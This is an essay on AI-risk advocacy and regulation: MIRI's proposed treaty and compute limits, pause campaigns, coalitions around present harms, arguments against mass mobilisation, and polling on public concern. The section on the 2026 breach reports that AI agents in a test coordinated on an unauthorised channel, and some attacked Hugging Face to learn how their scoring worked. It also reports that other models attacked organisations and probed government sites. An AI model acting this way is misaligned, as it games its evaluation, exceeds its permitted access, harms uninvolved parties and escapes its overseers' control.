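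The chip limit and the training limit work well together, because a small hidden cluster would need years to train a forbidden model from scratch. The limit on refinement is easier to break. Training usually runs at a third to a half of the chips' rated speed, and at that rate somebody with a downloaded model and 16 chips could exceed the limit in about five to seven months.

The developer of a permitted training run above the lowest limit would give a new international body its code, its data and an estimate of how much computation the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the body could examine the model at intervals and pause training. It would also monitor chip factories and approve sales of advanced chips. Countries could demand inspections at short notice, whistleblowers could report confidentially, and the American and Chinese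 governments would keep using their own spies.

These inspectors would need to know how much computation a machine uses, which is far easier to establish than its goals. Compliance is much harder to verify where the draft restricts research, which it has to do because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The international body could lower the limits, and its director could do so alone for 30 days in an emergency. The draft would also restrict work on more efficient training, better AI chips, and training across scattered computers. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Counting chips does not remove this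 difficulty, which Joy described in 2000.

Under the draft, signatories could impose sanctions on countries that refuse to join and, if everything else failed, use cyber or military means to attack a facility that was developing superintelligence. Hibbard expected a regulated superintelligence to find the outlaws, but under a ban no such machine would exist, so governments would have to find them themselves. A dispute between the two founders could be a worse problem, because they would be the only members of a governing council that decides unanimously, and it isn't obvious how such a council would rule against one of them.

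In the conference version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI therefore suggests smaller steps first, beginning with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. It also wants governments to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decide to. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian MPs that this need not mean stopping all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

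### The campaigns for a halt

MIRI mainly addresses politicians and their advisers. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) explained that it wants the public to call for regulation but leaves grassroots campaigning and protests to others.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises many of those protests. It demands a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. ControlAI, a London-based non-profit, mainly briefs legislators. It wants a ban on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful systems, while leaving room for specialised AI in fields such as medicine. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed a 20-year halt.

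Stop the AI Race asks the chief executive of each AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major developer credibly does the same. A company that makes this promise has to pause only if its rivals do too, which answers the usual excuse that pausing alone would only help a competitor. The condition also makes the promise easy to make, since one developer's refusal to pause would release all the others.

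The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published the best-known version of the demand in October 2025. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

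Voters can understand a demand to ban superintelligence in a few seconds, unlike Hibbard's draft rule with its reinforcement values and exemptions. But a law would have to specify when a company has started developing superintelligence and who determines whether scientists agree. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would settle when the ban applies, while also forbidding many systems that nobody considers superintelligent. People who support banning superintelligence may not support banning another GPT-4.

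### Starting from injuries people can see

Campaigners against present harms prefer to start with people who already have a grievance. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. It wants stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a say for workers in research and development.

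Parents have made the case for protection from present harms. In September 2025 Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine told a US Senate subcommittee about their teenage sons, who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Both families had sued the developers. Whether or not a court finds a company responsible, it can read the conversations and hear from the people who built the product, and it doesn't need witnesses to predict what a machine might do in ten years.

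AI-ethics researchers argue that campaigns about future machines can overlook what companies are doing now. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that regulators should concentrate on "very real and very present exploitative practices". They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Researchers have since tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms.

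Opponents of data centres have the most local complaint. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, citing electricity bills, water and pollution. Residents can understand these concerns without a theory of intelligence, and the town council that must approve a data centre usually meets nearby. This helps explain why voters passed so many measures against data centres in November 2026.

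There are few better ways to build a movement than organising around present harms. Injured people are likely to keep coming forward, they can say who injured them, and each victory gives the next campaign members and experience. The approach works less well against a danger that gives no warning. If the first serious harm from a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to organise.

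### What the camps could agree on

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought people from several of these camps to New Orleans to agree on common principles. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), released that March, contains 33 of them. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the declaration's supporters ranged from Bannon to progressives, labour unions and faith groups. The declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories.

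| Demand | Who presses for it | In the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | Supporters of a ban | Yes |
| A treaty and limits on computation | Supporters of a ban | No |
| Tests of chatbots for increased suicidal thoughts, before release | Child-safety groups | Yes |
| Collective bargaining over AI | Unions | No |
| Protection from discrimination by AI | AI-ethics researchers and unions | No |
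| Limits on data centres | Local opponents | No |
| Independent review before anyone develops a system that may be uncontrollable | Hibbard, in an earlier form | Yes |
| Public money to keep safer projects ahead | Hibbard | No |

The camps agreed most easily on companies' obligations to the public, including legal liability for developers and, in extreme cases, criminal penalties for executives. They left out the demands most likely to divide a coalition of unions, conservatives and business people, as well as most of the measures needed to make a ban work. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute published its own demands in a supplement.

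MIRI distrusts this way of working. It fears that legislation to prevent extinction will be "ground down into ineffective compromises", and it would rather tell politicians bluntly that everyone will die. The declaration gives that fear some support. It kept the ban almost intact, but it requires only a consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, where the October statement required a consensus that it *will* be. A convincing laboratory demonstration might establish that safe development is possible without showing that competing companies would all take the same care.

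The greater dilution comes from how little a signature commits anyone to. The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO's institute endorsed the declaration's five general headings without mentioning superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, four months after setting up a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He may think his version would meet the declaration's conditions, but a ban that a developer with that goal can support does not yet restrict much. A legislature could also pass the rules on labels, liability and children, leave out the ban, and satisfy many of the people who signed.

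Supporters of a coalition can answer that a pure demand with few voters behind it will not pass. In *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, the Future of Life Institute's press release, one backer described the declaration as a guide for a growing movement of ordinary Americans. The organisers' poll of 1,004 likely voters found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, nearly as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. But the poll measured agreement, not how much the issue matters to voters, and the parents and union members in the coalition may be the ones who make it a priority.

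### Whether present-harm rules reach the machine's goals

A limit on data centres would not change the goals that developers train into machines. A developer who cannot build in Virginia can train the same model, with the same rewards, in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Enough local refusals might slow the whole industry, which is why some supporters of a ban welcome them. In December 2025, Senator Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. But the alliance between people who object to a nearby data centre and people who fear superintelligence depends on the neighbours' complaints. If a company pays for its own power station and recycles its cooling water, it will satisfy many neighbours without addressing the fear of superintelligence.

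Most rules about jobs also apply too late to affect design, since they govern how employers use a finished system. The AFL-CIO's demand for a workers' voice in research and development is an exception, because it would give people other than the owners a say when developers choose what to reward a system for.

Hibbard wanted machines to weigh people's long-term happiness above their immediate pleasure. Child-safety rules come closest to this aim, and a parent suing a chatbot company wants something quite similar. The declaration's signatories want AI that does not cause addiction through manipulation, flattery or emotional attachment, and a developer can hardly achieve that while rewarding a model for keeping users talking. Liability also gives a company a reason to consider later harm during training, because it would have to pay for that harm.

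However, these rules protect customers, and the most dangerous system may have no customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before children could talk to them or employers could use them to replace staff. If a movement had won rules only for products on sale, those rules would not have covered the agents.

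## The case against mass mobilisation

Some opponents of a mass movement fear superintelligence as much as Hibbard did, but think public alarm produces clumsy rules or that loud warnings tempt more people to build it. Others fear the rules more than the machine, or believe campaigners exaggerate. Columnists often combine these four arguments, though they are hard to reconcile. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy, for example, has little reason to worry that talking about it will help anyone build it.

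### Leave it to the specialists

For years most people working on the dangers of advanced AI advised officials and companies and did not try to reach the wider public, an approach they call the inside game. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Hibbard in 2015, later managed AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field now called Coefficient Giving. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of sight. His examples of progress included government AI safety institutes, the draft EU code of practice, companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips. He thought public argument might be necessary but was far from sufficient.

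In September 2025 the policy researcher Anton Leicht warned in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that he thought the issue was poorly suited to a broad coalition. Organisers who mobilise the public cannot choose what it demands. The data-centre measures of November 2026 partly support his warning, since they do nothing about a machine's goals.

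Alarm can also produce a bill that is far too broad. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), chatbot companies would have to freeze every user's account until the user proved their age, for instance with government ID or biometric data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that this could tie every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. Once an issue stirs strong public feeling, few people may read the details. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute complained that opponents call any proposal for federal pre-emption "a gift to big tech" before seriously discussing its scope.

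An older case is less damning, because ordinary legislative work corrected a crude bill drafted in alarm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. By the time Congress passed the bill, it covered only people who knowingly helped somebody commit a crime.

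The best reply to the specialists is that much of what they won was voluntary. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. She adds that in 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway. The testers had expertise but no power to stop a release, and only a law could have given them that power.

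Parts of the AI safety field have since moved towards public campaigning. MIRI turned from technical research to politics in 2023. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* in September 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that the more technocratic wings of AI safety had hesitated over whether to talk to Bernie Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and whether a mass movement would be destructive. She said that after the Hugging Face break-in, the safety camp came into contact with a public already angry about data centres. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez told a general audience that the rules will depend on what voters understand and ask for.

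Leicht later turned his criticism on opponents of regulation, though his own view changed less. Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?* describes an essay in which he told them that their hands-off strategy was "on borrowed time", that delay would bring worse rules, and that they should accept moderate guardrails before panic took over. Specialists would still have plenty to do under this approach, even if a movement grows. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are already doing some of that work. Their *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* recommends policies that would do little harm if the risks prove overblown but would let a government slow automated AI research if the risks are real.

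### Rules that protect the largest firms

Supporters of light regulation argue that heavy rules sacrifice the benefits of AI and protect the leading companies from competition. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025, campaigns for deregulation and faster AI development.

Soon after the November elections, the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* offered a more careful version. Cato worries that a president could use safety powers to punish a company whose model produces content he dislikes. It would therefore let the government shut down a model only if the harm passes a clear threshold and the government proves its case to a judge. Anthropic has suggested setting such a threshold at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion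 in damage.

Hibbard instead put the burden of proof on developers, so his licensing would amount to a ban for as long as nobody can tell what a machine's goals are. Under Cato's rule, the same ignorance would favour the developer, and the government could seldom shut a machine down before it had done harm.

Cato does accept one reform that reaches development, which is to make companies liable for harm done by their AI agents. Under current law, employers are liable for harm their employees do in the course of business, but not for harm done by AI agents. The reform would cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants even less new law. In Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), he suggested that existing laws on cyberattacks are mostly adequate if the authorities enforce them and adapt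 them to AI.

The complaint about large firms goes back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and has it designed for its benefit, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recalls. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, Will Thibeau, a former executive at the software company Palantir, said that they wanted to entrench a "duopoly" through rules too expensive for start-ups, according to Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026). Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, noted in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models. During a slowdown, the leading developers could save billions on training, keep selling their existing models, and hope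 that the new rules hit their cheaper rivals.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raises a political version of this worry. TVW, the public-affairs broadcaster of Washington State, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get all their information through AI. Hibbard feared the same concentration of power, but he expected it to happen if the owners of AI were left unregulated.

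The risk of capture is a good reason to distrust a bill that a company has drafted, but a poor reason to keep the public out, because companies can shape rules more easily when nobody else is watching. Legislators can also write the exemption that start-ups need, as New York did with its revenue threshold. The industry does not act as if all regulation suited it, either. The backers of Leading the Future include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

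The objection that delay forgoes AI's benefits is harder to answer, and most of the dispute over it is about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lead to a million deaths that better medicine would have prevented, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. Counting only lives, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance that AI "kills us all" at about 10%. If a year's delay removed a hundredth of that risk, it would save eight million lives on average, eight times as many as it lost. Somebody who puts the whole risk at one in 100,000 would expect the delay to save at most 80,000 lives, less than a tenth of the number lost.

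### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone knows this probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. For AI catastrophe, they argue, there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

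"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. It distinguishes inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products with it and from getting organisations to use those products, which is slow. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

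If progress reaches society this slowly, people have time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse. They object most to what they call nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. Hibbard's licences and MIRI's treaty are both examples. They argue that such measures concentrate the market, and that one leaked model or one cheaper training method can undo them. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. For example, laboratories that synthesise DNA would screen their orders, and hospitals and power grids would get help finding security flaws in their software before attackers do.

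They are not allies of Leading the Future. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a "false tradeoff", and support transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better public understanding of AI. Better public understanding is half of what Hibbard asked for, but they disagree with him about coercion. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

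In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its risks abnormal, since new abilities can surprise even the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 that an intervention is extraordinary if it acts before harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Unlike an emergency order from the president, a statute that a movement wins in Congress does not bypass that process. They also conceded that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. Their programme could use some public pressure, but people seem unlikely to march for measures such as better hospital software.

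The 2025 essay located AI's benefits and risks mainly in deployment. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so slow adoption gave no protection. This weakens the essay's case, but Hugging Face survived, and its chief executive asked for little more than the enforcement of existing law, which is roughly what one would expect if AI were a normal technology.

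A larger test would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts such a loop within two to ten years and argues that it would invalidate the essay's assumptions about what AI cannot do. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now says that the framework holds "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs, but a government that waited for one might have very little time left to act. He evidently does not expect it soon. An August 2026 essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among their work in *At a glance*, reports from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In October 2026 he appeared on a New York Times podcast episode titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*, which is close to a flat denial of Hibbard's starting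 premise.

### Who pays for the alarm

A cruder form of the exaggeration argument holds that a few rich donors paid to create the alarm. In October 2026 the blogger Zvi, who sympathises with the safety groups, complained in *AI #189* that opponents were attacking anyone connected with those groups. Their main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has directed a great deal of money to work on AI risk.

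Funding for AI safety is concentrated. The major grantmakers are Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy's money has come mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from one donor, Vitalik Buterin.

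Companies and their executives now pay for advocacy too. Public First Action, which two former congressmen founded in 2025 to press for AI rules, has raised nearly $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million of that and later said the group could not spend the gift on election advertisements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million. Leading the Future, which campaigns against regulation, announced more than $100 million at its launch, about twice what Public First Action has raised. Both campaigns therefore rely on a few wealthy backers with a stake in the result.

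None of this shows that the warnings are false. It also does not explain the public mood very well. Muehlhauser, who helped to direct the largest of these fortunes, preferred quiet expert work to public campaigns, and residents can object to a data centre next door without a foundation's prompting. Donors may have more influence over which dangers researchers study. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on what models could do, and that remarkably little is known about how criminals and terrorists actually use them.

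### Advertising the prize

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea that people might otherwise have overlooked. A campaigner who warns that superintelligence would give its owner unmatched power also gives people a reason to build it. Hibbard's claim that intelligence is the ultimate source of power, for example, could be used to attract investors.

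The usual example is the founding of OpenAI. Many of its founders' emails became public when co-founder Elon Musk sued the company, and OpenAI published more in March and December 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. Each side was accusing the other of betrayal, so neither had much reason to publish a balanced selection.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). In that case, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, with some sort of non-profit holding the technology for the world. That November, in an email OpenAI later released, he planned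 bylaws that would require the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity. OpenAI announced its founding in December.

Musk was worried about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. By 2017 OpenAI's founders were suspicious of one another. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes two of them telling Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, by which they meant AI that outdoes humans).

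The emails show that people who believed AI to be both dangerous and inevitable started another company to build it. Suppose Altman put the chance of disaster at 20% if Google got there first and 10% if he did. If nobody can stop AI, starting a rival appears to cut the risk, and the more frightened he is, the better the idea looks. But Google's engineers may also believe that they are the safer developers, and two developers in a race have less time to be careful than one. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, both with safety as their stated purpose.

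The emails do not show that a public campaign caused any of this. There was no mass movement in 2015, and the threat Altman named was a competitor. Warnings did play some part. Altman had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog that February, and in 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But those warnings came from a book and a small circle of enthusiasts, and they reached people with the money and contacts to build a laboratory. Specialists who brief powerful people in private run this risk at least as much as organisers who speak at public meetings.

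Altman's argument also depended on his belief that nobody could stop AI, which he had no reason to doubt in 2015. A movement strong enough to get a law passed would weaken that belief and the excuse it provides for joining the race.

Governments may now be repeating the founders' reasoning. The New Indian Express quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", in the same month that he called fear of AI a hoax. He had accepted the claim that AI brings power and rejected the claim that it is dangerous, which is a worse result for someone who hoped to convey both than if he had rejected both.

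### What each argument predicts

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists should lead | Legislatures soon have to repair rules that they passed in alarm, while safeguards that experts negotiated quietly survive | Companies drop those safeguards when a competitor gains on them |
| Regulation should be light | After a law takes effect, small developers leave, the largest gain market share and useful products arrive later | Small developers keep entering and products keep coming |
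| AI is a normal technology | Large effects take decades, and better defences contain attacks and accidents | AI research accelerates itself, or a system does enormous damage before anyone adopts it |
| Donors bought the alarm | Concern stays low wherever safety groups spend nothing | Concern rises there too |
| Warnings attract competitors | New developers appear after prominent warnings and cite them as a reason | New developers appear after commercial successes and cite the market |

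Some of these tests will take longer than others. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, so economists could begin to compare how developers fare within a year or two. The AI Futures Project's forecast runs to about 2035, so a few uneventful years would not refute it. The record on competitors is already mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all cited danger, but Google bought DeepMind before most of the public warnings, and the many companies that followed ChatGPT in 2023 had just seen it become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

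## How public understanding of AI risk was built, 2000 to 2026

Hibbard's plan begins with an educated public. In the two decades after he proposed it, people learnt about AI risk mostly from films, famous scientists, news reports and the chatbots on their phones. Campaigners contributed to this, as did insiders who had built the machines and incidents in which the machines misbehaved.

### A subject for enthusiasts

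Joy's April 2000 essay brought the warning to readers of *Wired*, a technology magazine. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems, so his concern was hard to dismiss as a fear of computers. The Singularity Summits, which began at Stanford in 2006 and ran every year until 2012, mostly drew people who were already interested. They may have done more for the industry than for the public. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel around the time of the 2010 summit, and he invested in their new company, DeepMind.

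Films reached far more people. When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, for a story about AI in October 2026, he brought up *The Terminator* (1984), "where the robots came back and killed everybody", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The film is a poor guide to the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, because its machines set out to exterminate people, whereas Yudkowsky feared a machine that kills them while pursuing some other goal. Theusch's biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

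In 2023 Bruce Reed, a White House official, told the Associated Press that President Joe Biden had found more to worry about with AI after seeing a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. That October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

### Famous readers and long lists of signatures

Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, so its designers might get only one chance to choose the goal well. The book became a bestseller, but famous people spread its conclusion further than the book did. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial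 intelligence could end the human race. Most people who heard either remark would have heard the conclusion without Bostrom's reasons for it.

The Future of Life Institute used this attention to gather support for two open letters in 2015. In January it called for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, in a letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Its July letter opposing autonomous weapons drew more than 30,000 signatures. The Institute didn't ask the public to do anything in either letter. In 2017 it released a short film for a wider audience, *Slaughterbots*, which showed swarms of tiny drones murdering students. Millions of people watched it online.

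In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people who had never read about AI could try it. The Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, gathered more than 30,000 signatures. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He was warning about a technology he had helped develop, having shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks that chatbots use. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

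Before 2023, a newspaper reader might reasonably have thought that only outsiders worried about extinction. Those signatures put the people selling AI, who continued to sell it, on record as worrying too.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was published in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. The Institute's statement against superintelligence followed in October and had more than 100,000 signatures within months. Online video probably reached more people than either. 80,000 Hours' July 2025 film about a forecast in which superintelligence arrives within a few years has had several million views on YouTube. By September 2026, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) credited the cause with a following of millions. But watching a video or signing a statement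 takes almost no effort, and people who seek out a film about superintelligence may already be worried.

### The breach, and what people heard about it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month Anthropic admitted that its models had attacked three organisations. Twice in a few weeks, the public heard from a leading company that it had lost control of its machines.

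The details came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report alongside two by outside groups, METR and Redwood. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

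Agence France-Presse (2026) headlined its story *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. A reader would have remembered the hundreds of agents acting together, but their motive matters more to Hibbard's case because it concerns what a developer rewards. The agents had learnt to score well, and they attacked Hugging Face, an uninvolved company, to find out how they were being scored. That is harder to fit into a headline, and a voter who missed it could easily conclude that the remedy is better computer security.

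Insiders were also speaking out more. Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July. In early September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". In 2003 Hibbard had suggested embedding inspectors in design teams, though he wanted the law to require them.

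People heard about this as political news. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Trump called the warnings a hoax and, Fortune reports, resisted a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Two days later, news broke that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had also probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

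By November the companies' warnings had reached election campaigns. After winning re-election, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used them to attack the industry's leaders: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction" (NDTV Profit, 2026). There was less sign of a mass movement on the streets. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety in early October, a small group stood outside City Hall with placards.

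### Who did the teaching?

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked American adults nearly the same question since 2021. It asks whether the growing presence of AI in everyday life leaves them mainly concerned, mainly excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the dates and wording. In 2021 Pew described what AI programs do before asking the question, so the first row is slightly less comparable with the others.

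| Survey dates | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the rise came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. It is hard to tell what caused it, because in those months ChatGPT spread, the Institute published its pause letter, Hinton left Google and the company heads signed the statement on extinction.

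Public opinion shifted similarly in Switzerland. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put the same questions to 1,514 Swiss residents in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They described seven decisions that an organisation might hand to a machine, and acceptance fell significantly for four of them. The share of answers that called the use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving a decision entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. Because the questions were about ordinary decisions, on which a letter about extinction has little bearing, the results suggest that ChatGPT and the heavy news coverage of it caused much of the shift. But the Swiss news covered the letters too, so they may also have contributed.

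The later campaigns had no visible effect on answers to Pew's question. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the October statement both came out between the surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, when concern rose from 50% to 52%. The margin of error on the second figure alone is 1.8 points. However, a reader can come to fear superintelligence without feeling any differently about AI in daily life, which is what Pew asks about.

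Young adults are an exception to the flat trend. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern among people under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 61% to 73%. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a similar rise in Gallup's polling of workers. In September 2026, 27% worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Fear for one's job seems a likelier explanation for the growing concern than a campaign about extinction, though neither survey asked people why their views had changed.

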